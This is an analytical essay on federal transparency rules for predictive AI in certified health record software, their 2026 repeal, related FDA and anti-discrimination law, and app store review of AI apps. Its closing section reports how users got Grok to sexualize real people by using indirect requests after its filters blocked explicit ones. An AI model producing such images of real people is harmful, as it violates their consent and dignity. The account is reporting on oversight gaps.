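The fields suited risk scores better than language models. If a model took only free text as input, ONC let the record maker state that race, language, social circumstances and similar variables were not in the training data. That is true only in that the data had no separate columns for them. Doctors' notes and patients' messages often mention them, and a language model can learn from those mentions.

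### Who could read and edit them

The software had to let "a limited set of identified users" read the fields in plain language. The hospital chose those users and could limit access to the staff who buy and install software. ONC had first proposed that users be able to see the information on screen or through a link, but dropped that wording after some commenters warned of cluttered screens. The rule did not require doctors to read the fields, but ONC recommended reading them because a hospital that relies on a discriminatory tool may break civil rights law.

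The chosen users could also change the entries and add their own fields. In one of ONC's examples, a hospital tests a tool on its own patients at installation and again three months later. The company that makes the record software may not know about the second test, so the hospital needs to be able to replace the old result itself.

Some commenters feared that customers would distort the record makers' descriptions. Others worried that a user might rewrite the intended-use entry for a tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved as a medical device. ONC answered that the entry only describes the tool and does not determine what the FDA has approved it to do. Record makers were not responsible for their customers' edits and could display the original text beside the edited version.

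ONC declined a request to make the fields public, saying it wanted to learn from the first years of the policy. But it pointed out that users of certified software already have the right to discuss this kind of information openly.

For alerts that follow fixed rules, the software also had to let doctors give feedback and let the hospital export it, including what the doctor did in response. ONC did not extend this requirement to predictive tools. That seems a missed opportunity, since a hospital could have learned that its model was performing badly from a log of the sepsis warnings its doctors overrode.

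### Risk management

The record maker also had to manage the risks of each predictive tool it supplied, through three practices. It had to analyze possible harms under eight headings (validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy), take steps to reduce the risks it found, and set governance policies and controls for the tool, including how the company acquires, manages and uses data.

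ONC took the eight headings from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but let record makers use any method and be more rigorous with some tools than with others. ONC suggested, among other activities, making plans for controlling changes to a tool and for validating it again as it changes. Such plans would be valuable for a model that changes every few months, but ONC did not require them.

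Each maker of health record software had to post a summary of its practices online, where anyone could read it without registering. Its certification body had to review the summary before issuing a certificate. The summary did not have to reveal code or explain how the developer had tuned the model. ONC had also proposed requiring companies to compile detailed documentation and hand it over on request, which would have let the regulator compare the summary with the work it described, but the final rule left this requirement out.

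### What the certificate covered

The certificate applied to the record software (a "Health IT Module" in the rule), not to any model inside it. A company could earn the certificate without supplying any predictive tools, as long as its software contained the fields, let the right people edit them, and let a hospital switch on tools from elsewhere. The requirements were meant to give users enough information to judge whether a predictive tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC wrote that they were "not aimed at approving or guaranteeing the quality" of the tools or the models behind them.

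A record maker showed that it met the criterion by attestation, which meant declaring to its certification body that its software conformed. According to ONC, testing was not required, and there was no test tool or procedure. Companies had also met the older decision support criterion by attestation.

A certification body could ask for documents to support the declaration, and the record maker had to apply a user-centered design process to the new functions, including tests with users. Under the older criterion, according to SLI Compliance's *ONC New*, ONC had asked certification bodies to look at how products showed source attributes to users whenever the bodies carried out reactive surveillance, which follows a complaint or other sign of trouble. But before the software was certified, nobody outside the company had to open it, find the sepsis tool and check whether its fields were filled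 in, let alone accurate.

eClinicalWorks had passed a scripted test twice without having the function that the test was for, so a test procedure would not have guaranteed much. Attestation is weaker still. A company that lied in its declaration might have faced the same kind of fraud case as eClinicalWorks, but a company that truthfully described a poor model had nothing to fear from the rule.

### The "supplied by" boundary

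The 2023 proposal would have covered any predictive tool that a certified record "enables or interfaces with." A record would enable a tool if the tool's calculations ran inside the record. It would interface with a tool that ran elsewhere if it launched the tool or showed users the tool's output. Makers of certified records would have declared, "yes" or "no," whether their software did either.

Companies that make health record software objected that they could not answer the question. Hospitals connect outside apps to the software without telling its maker, which often has no contract with the apps' developers. A company that truthfully answered "no" might have had to change its answer months later because of one customer. Most would have answered "yes" to be safe, which would have defeated the purpose of asking.

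In the final rule, ONC dropped the declaration and limited the duties to tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module." A hospital that wants a tool that warns of sepsis could get one in four ways.

When the record maker built the AI itself, it had to complete the 31 fields and apply the risk management practices. It could do this without anyone else's help because it had the training data and its own test results.

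**Another company builds the tool, and the record maker includes it in its product.** The record maker still had to do all of this, because it had "taken on stewardship and accountability" for the tool by offering it to customers. ONC gives the example of a record maker that builds in another company's large language model. The rule placed no duty on the other company, so the record maker had to get the information through its contract with that company. ONC expected two companies working so closely to manage this. A record maker could refuse to bundle a sepsis tool from a startup that would not answer its questions. It probably had less leverage over the developer of a leading language model, which has many other customers.

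When a hospital bought an AI tool directly from another company, the maker of the health record software had to provide only empty fields for information about the tool and a way to switch it on. The hospital could ask the seller for that information and enter it, but the rule didn't require the hospital to do so or the seller to provide it.

When a hospital built its own tool, the record maker again supplied the empty fields, but nobody had to fill them in. ONC noted that doctors may use such a tool without knowing how their colleagues built or evaluated it, and thought the fields could help.

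A tool that the hospital bought or built might take its data from the certified record and show its warnings there too. ONC says the record maker was not accountable for the fields even then. A nurse could therefore see two sepsis warnings on the same certified screen, one from a tool with 31 completed fields and the other from a tool with none. She could not tell from the certification which warning came from which tool, and ONC declined a suggestion that the software label outside tools.

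If a laboratory uses a model to produce a test result and sends the result to the record, the record maker has not supplied that model. If the record maker owns a subsidiary that builds models, the subsidiary's tools count as the record maker's own. One commenter asked about a hospital or a second company modifying an outside company's software so that it became predictive. ONC would treat the modified software as a new outside tool, and the record maker would be responsible for it only if the record maker supplied it.

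### When the model changed

If the record maker supplied the sepsis tool and replaced the model inside it in March, the criterion did not require a new test, because it had never required one. The record maker did have to correct the fields. From January 1, 2025, it had to keep reviewing its source attributes, risk management practices and public summary, and update them "as necessary." ONC added this duty because models and their data change, and an out-of-date description could lead a hospital to use a tool on the wrong patients.

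The fields were poorly designed for tracking such a change. Advice based on fixed rules had to carry its release date and the date of any revision, but the 31 fields for predictive tools included neither. They also had no place for a version number, or for the name of the underlying model when a tool ran on another company's language model. If a record maker replaced one language model with another and revised the performance figures, a user would notice only by remembering the old figures. A hospital could add a version field, but it would have to learn about each change to keep the field current.

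A user might have looked instead at the field on how often the tool is updated, but that was one of the 11 fields the record maker could mark as unavailable.

### Blank fields

ONC first proposed that the software point out every missing attribute, including for tools that the software's maker had not supplied. It thought users needed to know when information was missing, whoever had developed the tool. Some commenters agreed that seeing what was missing would help doctors judge how far to trust a tool. Others called the phrase "not available" unfair to outside companies and misleading to users.

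The final rule required these notices only for tools that the record maker supplied, and only for the 11 fields on external validation, outside and local performance, effects on patients, and updates. The other 20 fields had to be complete. ONC allowed an exception for tools based on published formulas, whose original training data the record maker may be unable to get. The record maker could then say that some of the required information was unavailable and that nobody could recreate it.

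ONC compared the effect to the market for used cars, where buyers can choose between a car with a full record of its accidents and owners and one without. Hospitals would come to expect full entries and avoid tools with gaps, so developers would start filling the gaps. This works best if a hospital can easily choose another tool. A hospital that has spent years installing one company's record system may well use that company's sepsis tool, even if its entries have gaps, because it is already there.

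One commenter warned that record makers would have a reason to leave out anything that might show bias. Limiting the notices to 11 fields only partly addressed this concern, because those fields include the results of independent tests. ONC required a record maker to add such results once it knew of them. If the rule had been in force in 2021, Epic would presumably have had to report the Michigan findings after they came out. But a record maker did not have to arrange an outside test, and could mark the field as unavailable if none had been done. If it paid for a test and got a bad result, it had to disclose it.

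### Objections from industry

Record makers complained that collecting all this information would take staff away from improving their own software. Several commenters wanted the rule to cover only high-risk tools. ONC refused, arguing that a tool with a low risk for each patient, such as one that predicts missed appointments, can still affect the health care of millions. It expected the change to "supplied by" to remove much of the burden, especially for smaller companies, many of which supply no predictive tools and would have little to do beyond adding the fields.

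Technology companies, insurers and trade associations also said that the fields would expose trade secrets, and some feared that competitors could reconstruct a model from them. Small developers also worried that a large record maker might use their entries to compete with them. When ONC asked for specifics, commenters mentioned how developers choose input and output variables, the model's internal settings, and the results of tuning.

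ONC replied that it was not asking for any of that. It wanted roughly the information a medical journal would require before publishing a study of the model, and it thought the public benefit outweighed any remaining concern. It also let makers of health record software build the fields so that an outside company could enter its information without the software maker seeing it.

ONC was right that most of the list is harmless. A statement that a sepsis model is meant for adults in hospital, for example, would not let anyone rebuild the model. But ONC also said that the fields need not give detailed specifics of how developers had defined their input and output variables. Epic's first sepsis model, for instance, had relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Under the 2024 rule, a record maker could have written that its tool predicts sepsis without saying what it had counted as sepsis.

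Several commenters said that the rule duplicated the work of the FDA, which regulates some decision support software as medical devices. ONC had worked with the FDA to align their requirements, and it pointed to items that FDA guidance on decision support did not explicitly describe, such as measures of fairness and performance on a hospital's own patients. Federal law exempts some software from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. ONC thought that the source attributes could help a tool meet this condition, with a possible saving for its developer. If so, completing them might help keep the tool outside FDA review, although ONC's own program would not examine the tool's quality either.

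The most basic objection was that ONC was regulating the wrong companies. Record makers said they should not have to police other developers' tools, and one commenter argued that regulating whoever creates the alerts, often an outside business or a hospital, would be more efficient. Another commenter pointed out that ONC has authority only over certified health software, so the rule would create an imbalance between companies that make it and companies that don't. ONC agreed that the market for outside tools was growing, but it believed that record makers' tools were still a substantial part of the overall market. It also hoped that customers would press the other developers for the same information.

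## The 2026 repeal and the rules that remain

The 31 source attributes lasted less than two years. On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed abolishing them (Federal Register, 2025), and it finalized the change on October 26, 2026, in a rule called HTI-5. From December 28, 2026, a company can get its health record software federally certified without telling hospitals anything about the predictive tools it supplies.

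ONC argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for nondiscrimination law. Both cover some of the tools in a hospital's record software. But a tool that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device can be badly inaccurate without breaking either set of rules, as long as it is equally inaccurate for everyone.

### What HTI-5 removes

ONC's fact sheet on its proposal lists 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the final rule removes only 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. ONC kept its requirements on privacy, security, usability and quality management. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC stopped well short of the overhaul it first planned.

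It went ahead with its changes on AI, and the final rule drops the source attributes, the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, and the duty to keep both up to date. All but three of the rule's amending instructions take effect on December 28, 2026, and the other three on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The AI changes take effect on the earlier date, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary published on a blog about medicine and AI.

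The repeal also removes some older requirements. The deleted paragraphs covered alerts that follow fixed rules as well as predictive tools. Since the 2014 edition, certified software had let doctors look up who funded the fixed-rule alerts. A hospital might want to know, for example, that a drug company paid for Practice Fusion's opioid alert.

The proposal would keep the rest of the decision support criterion. Certified software would still have to let hospitals switch on predictive tools, but it would have to support fewer kinds of patient data in them. Makers of health record software had complained that they had to support tools using any item in a national data standard, including whether a phone number was a home or mobile number. That complaint seems fair, but ONC could fix the problem by shortening the list of data without changing the source attributes.

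ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%, and it covers the whole rule, not just the changes on AI.

### ONC's reasons

In the proposal, ONC gave four reasons for removing the AI requirements: clinicians weren't using the source attributes, the expected benefits had not appeared, the requirements covered some companies but not their competitors, and the burden was holding back innovation.

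ONC also cited President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to AI, which directed agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. ONC had proposed the source attributes six months before Biden's order but said many of its aims matched the order's.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in a letter to the health department. The California Department of Justice (2026) noted that courts have held that a presidential order does not excuse an agency from justifying a change to its rules. If that is right, the four reasons have to justify the repeal on their own.

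### Whether anyone read the source attributes

ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. But people could have used the fields regularly without leaving any public evidence, because ONC had not required anyone to count how often users opened them, and hospitals could limit access to a few employees. Record makers could presumably have counted from their own software, but ONC cited no such count. A finding that users at 50 hospitals opened the fields twice in a year, for example, would have been a strong argument for repeal.

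Its claim that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the fields was based on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to fill them in. The fields had then been mandatory for less than four months. After the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

The claim about clinicians is still probably true, because a doctor with a waiting room full of patients won't stop to read how a developer validated a risk score. But as Nonalgorithmic argues, the main readers were always going to be the hospital staff who buy software, run the AI committee and oversee safety. Some commenters told ONC the same thing, and a large majority of all commenters opposed the repeal. If a committee reads the entries for a sepsis tool once, before buying it, the view count will be tiny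 even when the policy is working.

California's evidence that hospitals want this information comes partly from an inquiry Bonta's office began in August 2022. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how vendors built their models, and said vendors kept important information secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

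The letter is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but it can't show that the fields fixed the problem, because the inquiry began more than two years before they became mandatory. The letter also doesn't give the number of hospitals or name any that rejected or replaced a tool because of information in the fields.

California also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated AI transparency as important. That figure is weak evidence, because people who join such a group already care about the subject and few people would call transparency unimportant. The coalition's model cards are better evidence. It has introduced them in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, which suggests that some large hospital groups want the information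 enough to adopt a system for it.

In June 2026, HHS leaders said the health sector still wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

There is fairly good evidence that hospitals want to know more about their tools, but almost none on whether they used these 31 fields. California advised revising the fields if users found them difficult. ONC could also have required makers of health record software to report how often people opened the fields, then decided a year or two later whether to keep them.

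### The missing benefits

In 2024, ONC predicted that hospitals would use the source attributes to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, about twice what it now expects all of HTI-5 to save. The two estimates cover different periods, and the $3 billion is an upper limit, but the comparison shows why it matters whether the benefits were real.

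ONC now says the benefits of the source attribute fields are not appearing, because it has found no published research showing that the fields helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. It wrote this less than a year after the fields became mandatory. Wong, Otles and colleagues' study of Epic's first sepsis model came out more than a year after the last hospital stay it covered, so a study of the fields could hardly have come out by December 2025, whether or not they worked.

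More than 100 organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, eight months after the fields became mandatory. This does favor ONC, since the fields evidently did not push those hospitals to switch quickly. ONC's $3 billion figure was also probably optimistic, because the rule let each company choose its own measure of accuracy, which makes it hard to compare two tools.

A record maker that looks for possible harms in its sepsis model and reduces them can protect patients even if no hospital reads about that work. Low use and missing benefits are therefore not reasons to drop the risk management duty, and ONC's case for dropping it depends on its arguments about competitors and burden.

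### Uneven coverage and burden

ONC's best argument for the repeal is that its rule covered makers of electronic health records but not startups that sold similar tools directly to hospitals. The EHR Association called this unequal coverage "simply unacceptable," and ONC acknowledged that it has no authority to treat similar technologies alike.

The record makers had helped create the gap by objecting to ONC's 2023 proposal, which would have covered outside tools too. Their two positions are consistent, because they had objected to being responsible for other companies' products. But the repeal ends the unequal treatment by freeing everyone from the requirements. California called this a "lowest common denominator" approach.

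Rules that covered only the record makers still applied to widely used software. California cites a 2022 ONC report finding that nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals, and about three-quarters of office-based doctors, used certified software. According to ONC's proposal, three companies (Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH) supply most of the country's health record systems. Their tools are already built into the software hospitals use, so some extra paperwork seems unlikely to have lost them many sales.

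ONC reported that developers found the requirements burdensome and harmful to growth. It did not name any tool that a company had delayed or abandoned because of them, or say how much of the estimated savings would come from removing the AI requirements. California argued in its letter that hospitals adopt AI more readily if they trust it, so transparency could speed up innovation. That is plausible, but the letter includes no measurements to support it.

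### Opening records to outside AI

Tools from outside companies will probably become more important, partly because ONC wants them to. In the final rule, ONC says it will focus certification on the interfaces that connect other software to a record. It wants these interfaces to let software do more than read data and hopes they will support AI, including through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for applications to supply information to language models.

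ONC also considered limiting record makers' power to refuse such connections. Federal rules already prohibit "information blocking," or unreasonable interference with access to electronic health information. ONC proposed to state that this includes access by autonomous AI systems, and to remove an exception that lets companies turn down outside parties who want to modify data in a record. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC postponed these changes.

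If ONC adopts these changes later, a record maker that refuses to connect an AI agent could have to defend its refusal, although other exceptions, such as the one for preventing harm, would still be available. The reason for the change is sound, because a dominant company can use safety as an excuse to keep out competitors. But a record maker has to be able to refuse unsafe software if it is to act as a gatekeeper, and fear of an information blocking complaint will make it more reluctant to exclude a badly tested model.

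### What the FDA regulates

FDA oversight of tools that count as medical devices is much stronger than the source attributes were. The FDA can require evidence that a device works and can approve plans for future changes to its model. Its rules also apply to both startups and makers of electronic health records, which addresses the complaint about uneven coverage. However, Congress has excluded much hospital software from the definition of a device.

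The exclusions are in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016. One covers administrative software, including tools for scheduling appointments, billing, managing population health, and predicting patients' use of services from past insurance claims. A model that predicts missed appointments is therefore very unlikely to be a device.

Another exclusion covers electronic patient records that are equivalent to a paper chart. Health professionals must have created or handled the records, ONC's program must have certified the software, and the function must not interpret or analyze the records for diagnosis or treatment. Certified software can store and display a patient's temperature without FDA review, but the exclusion does not cover a sepsis model, because the model analyzes the chart.

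The maker of a sepsis model would have to rely on a separate exclusion for decision support. To qualify, software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must advise a health professional rather than a patient, and let that professional independently review the basis for its advice. An alert that cites a known interaction between two drugs meets these conditions easily. A model that shows only a risk score may not, because the doctor can't tell how it reached the number.

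In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision support. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exclusion.

The FDA's guidance also does not always match what hospitals run. In 2022, the agency listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA clearance.

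The tool that drafts replies to patients is harder to classify. It advises a doctor, who can compare the draft with the patient's chart but can't see why the model left out the advice to call the clinic. The FDA has not decided how to handle such tools. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on the "unique risks" of generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

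ONC is therefore right that the FDA regulates the safety of some algorithms, but many of the tools that the 2024 rule covered are outside the FDA's authority.

### What nondiscrimination law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies it to "patient care decision support tools." Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic described this regulation as the only federal minimum standard left for tools outside FDA review.

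The duty falls on the hospital, which usually did not build the tool. Until HTI-5, the hospital could learn from one of the source attributes whether a tool used race, sex, age and similar variables. ONC has removed an easy way to comply with the regulation it is relying on. This is the most persuasive argument in California's letter.

The repeal could even give hospitals a reason not to ask developers about possible discrimination. When HHS issued the regulation, it said that in judging whether a hospital had made reasonable efforts, it might consider whether the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. HHS might therefore treat a hospital that never asked more leniently than one that asked and did nothing.

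Looking for sensitive inputs also misses some kinds of bias. California's letter describes a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used the result as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm selected too few of them. A hospital looking for tools that use race would have missed this problem. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but someone would have had to discover the bias first.

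Looking for inputs labeled "race" also reveals little about a language model, which can pick up race from text. In a study led by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, two language models suggested medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case description omitted the patient's race, but not when the description stated it.

Some tools may fall outside both the FDA's rules and this regulation. The University of California San Francisco found that an algorithm for predicting missed appointments led clinics to double-book poor and marginalized patients more often than others. Scheduling software is not a medical device, and choosing an appointment slot is arguably not a clinical decision. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination should still apply. Bonta's office has also warned that double-booking patients based on such predictions could violate California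 law, as could using AI to draft misleading messages to patients.

Nondiscrimination law does not require tools to be effective. If Epic's first sepsis model had missed two-thirds of cases in every racial, sex and age group, a hospital could have used it without discriminating against anyone.

### Europe's rules for records and AI

The European Union, by contrast, is adding requirements. Its European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force in March 2025, will require every health record system on the EU market to include two standard components, one that lets the system exchange data in a common European format and one that logs who has looked at a patient's data. The requirements apply from March 2029 to systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and from March 2031 to those that handle images, laboratory results and discharge reports.

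The manufacturer of a record system must test the two components in a digital testing environment, prepare technical documents, and declare that the system conforms. Like the American AI criterion, this process relies largely on the manufacturer's own statements, although national authorities can investigate systems and order them off the market.

In Europe, by contrast, an outside company that claims its high-risk AI system works with the standard components of health records must show that the system meets the relevant requirements for data exchange and logging. Medical device makers have similar duties. A startup that makes this claim about a sepsis tool must meet the requirements even if it sells directly to the hospital, and the record maker doesn't have to vouch for the tool. ONC lacked the authority to copy this approach.

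Meeting the Health Data Space requirements shows that an AI tool can read a European health record and that the system logs access to it, but not that the model is accurate. The AI Act regulates model quality by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data, achieve suitable accuracy and allow human oversight. The EU is phasing these duties in. Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside assessment, or if it sorts emergency patients by urgency. A tool that drafts routine replies to patients could well fall outside both categories.

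Europe regulates the host and the model under separate laws, which are linked when an AI company claims that its product works with health records. The American rule tried to regulate both through the host's certificate. The European arrangement is more complete as written, but its requirements for health records will not begin to apply for more than two years, so there are no results yet to compare with those of the American program.

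### What hospitals can get by contract

Under HTI-5, hospitals can still demand the same information themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 source attributes into purchase agreements and requiring new answers whenever the model changes. Health record vendors have already completed the attributes for their current tools, so continuing to supply them should take little extra work. Hospitals could also ask for items the federal list lacked, such as a version number, the name of any underlying language model, and notice before the vendor replaces that model.

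Some makers of health record software may keep the fields anyway. ONC made the same prediction about another criterion it proposed to remove, a list of patients' implanted devices, because removing a working feature costs money and annoys customers. But once companies no longer have to update the fields, the contents can go out of date, and a hospital that reads last year's accuracy figures for this year's model might be worse off than if it had read none.

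Whether a hospital gets this information will depend largely on its bargaining power. Kaiser Permanente can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor provides it. A rural hospital with one record system and no AI committee probably can't, and it has fewer people to check a tool itself. Federal certification gave both hospitals the same information. The coalition's model cards may help smaller hospitals if large customers make them standard, since a vendor can reuse a card it filled in for another hospital.

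Contracts also change what happens when a vendor lies. Under the federal program, a record maker that made a false declaration could face a fraud case like the one against eClinicalWorks. If a vendor now gives false answers about a model, the hospital may have to sue for breach of contract or hope that a state takes action. The Texas attorney general did so in 2024, settling with a health AI developer over allegedly false claims about its products.

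Hospitals will need their own records of how tools perform, because no federal certification rule will require vendors to keep checking. Nonalgorithmic recommends logging the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. This may be partly because the software is designed to pass doubtful cases to people, but without records nobody would know how large the difference was. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of this only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation,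 a digital rights group, sued for the documents.

Medicare could demand answers from those companies because it was paying them. A hospital has similar leverage over its electronic health record vendor, but usually has none over the AI company whose model the vendor uses. If the vendor's contract with the AI company doesn't require notice of changes to the model, the vendor can't promise the hospital that notice.

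## App store review and AI apps

Apple and Google have much more power over the maker of an AI app than a hospital has over its record vendor. Most phone users get their apps from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and either company can refuse an app, block an update or remove the app from its store. The two companies write the rules, judge the apps and take a share of the sales.

Both stores ban apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Journalists and researchers kept finding such apps in both in 2026, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well store review controls what an AI model produces.

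### What a reviewer can see

A developer sends Apple a package containing the app's code and screens, along with a description and a completed age-rating questionnaire. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and Apple scans each one for malware. The developer must provide a demo account if the app needs a login, switch on any servers the app depends on, and describe each new feature in notes for the reviewer.

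The package a developer submits to Apple contains all of a simple calculator app, but the package for an AI app may contain little more than a text box and the code that sends the user's words to a model on a remote server. The reviewer can test the app as any customer could, but she sees only how the model running that day answers the requests she thinks of. She can't see the model's weights, the system prompt or any filters on the server, and the developer can change any of these after the review without submitting anything to Apple.

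Apple can see more of a model that runs on the phone than one that runs on a server, if the weights are in the app package. Even then, Apple lets apps download extra resources when they first open, and a developer could argue that new weights are data, not code.

### The rules on AI

Apple mostly applies general rules to AI apps. These were the main ones in 2026:

| Apple's rule | What it requires | What a reviewer can check |
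|---|---|---|
| Objectionable content (1.1) | No pornographic material, and nothing "just plain creepy" | Answers to the requests she tries |
| User-generated content (1.2) | A filter, a way to report content, a way to block abusive users, and contact details | Whether the buttons exist, and whether the filter stops her own attempts |
| Chatbots and mini apps (4.7) | The developer answers for software outside the package, filters it and limits access by age | The same, plus the age check |
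| Downloaded code (2.5.2) | No downloading of code that adds or changes features | The code in the package, but not what a server sends later |
| Third-party AI (5.1.2(i)) | Disclosure and permission before personal data goes to another company's AI | The consent screen |
| Hidden features (2.3.1, and 2.5.19 since October 2026) | No hidden, dormant or undocumented features | Features that appear during the review |

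Apple's chatbot rule makes an app's developer responsible for everything the chatbot does, regardless of where the model runs or who built it. ONC limited the duties of companies that make health record software to the tools they supplied, partly because hospitals connect outside tools without telling those companies. Apple can impose a broader duty because every developer signs a contract with it.

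The rule on downloaded code does not appear to cover model replacement. If a developer replaces the model on its server, the phone downloads no new code, although the app may behave very differently. Apps that write software are harder to review because a reviewer can't examine programs that customers haven't created yet. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*, an index of its coverage, lists a report that Apple quietly blocked updates for popular "vibe coding" apps, which let people create programs by describing them to an AI.

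Apple added the sentence on third-party AI in November 2025. According to iDrop News' *Apple's New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps*, developers must "clearly disclose where personal data will be shared" and get explicit permission first. Apple enforces this rule. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer complains that Apple repeatedly rejected an app because it did not clearly explain what data it sent to an AI service, name the recipient and ask permission. The rule is easy to check because the consent screen is part of the app. The screen can also show which company runs the model, information that ONC's 31 source attributes did not include.

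For some medical apps, Apple checks the developer's credentials. A drug dosage calculator must come from a drug manufacturer, hospital, university, insurer, pharmacy or other approved body, or have approval from the FDA or a foreign equivalent. Apple can verify either condition much more easily than it can verify the doses.

Google has a policy specifically for AI, covering apps that include those built around a chatbot and those that generate images or video from prompts. These apps must prevent the generation of banned content, such as material that exploits children, and let users flag offensive output without leaving the app. Google announced the flagging requirement in October 2023 (Google, 2024).

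Google holds developers responsible for what their apps generate. Requiring them to "prevent" certain output is a demanding standard, because nobody can guarantee what a model will never produce. But users flag such output to the developer, so Google may not hear about a failure unless someone also complains to Google.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok gained the ability to edit images in late 2025, with almost no safeguards, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. By January 2026, people on X were repeatedly asking it to alter ordinary photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear, and some of the pictures showed minors. The OECD's *Apple Threatens Removal of Grok AI App Over Sexualized Deepfake Scandal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of sexualized images in the millions.

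Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the heads of Apple and Google that month, asking the companies to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem. Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google* includes their best argument, that the companies defend their stores in court as safer than downloading apps directly. Keeping Grok in the stores would undermine that defense.

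Apple said little in public, but in April NBC News obtained Apple's letter replying to the senators. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* summarizes it. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple found that X and Grok both violated its guidelines and told their developers to produce a plan for better moderation. The developers submitted an update to Grok, but Apple rejected it because the changes did not go far enough.

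The developers then submitted new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations," but it rejected Grok and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes only one rejection before the approval, so the number of attempts is unclear.

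In June 2026 Apple added a similar procedure to its rule on user-generated content. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple will ask a developer to remove offending content and provide a plan for complying with the rule. Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until the developer shows improvement. Egregious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal.

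### What Apple's approval could establish

Apple was reviewing an app, but the images came from xAI's servers, which people could also reach through X and the web. Rejecting an update left the previous version on people's phones, connected to the same servers. The rejections could only put pressure on xAI to change what the servers did.

xAI did change it. The company first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing people into revealing clothes. Apple's threat may have helped, but the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had all opened investigations by late January. Any of them could have had the same effect.

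9to5Mac and iDrop News both quote Apple's letter, but neither reports a test or a pass mark for "substantially improved." Apple could have written 500 requests to undress people, tested each submission with them, and repeated the test every month after approval. This would have required only ordinary user accounts, and repeating the test is one way to notice that a remote model has changed.

Grok behaved better after approval but still sexualized real people. NBC News found dozens of sexualized images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over about a month in spring 2026. There were far fewer than in January, and none of the recent material included obvious photos of children. Grok no longer seemed to obey explicit requests to undress someone, but people could still get it to dress women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes, or to move a lingerie model's outfit onto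 someone else's photo. X replied that it had "extensive safeguards" against misuse. iDrop News attributed the drop mainly to the novelty wearing off.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April report, *Dangerous by Design*. Both apps blocked its attempts to remove women's clothes from uploaded photos. This is consistent with NBC's findings, because NBC's examples used less direct requests. NBC also found the images in its examples on X, so they don't show whether the app Apple had approved was making them.

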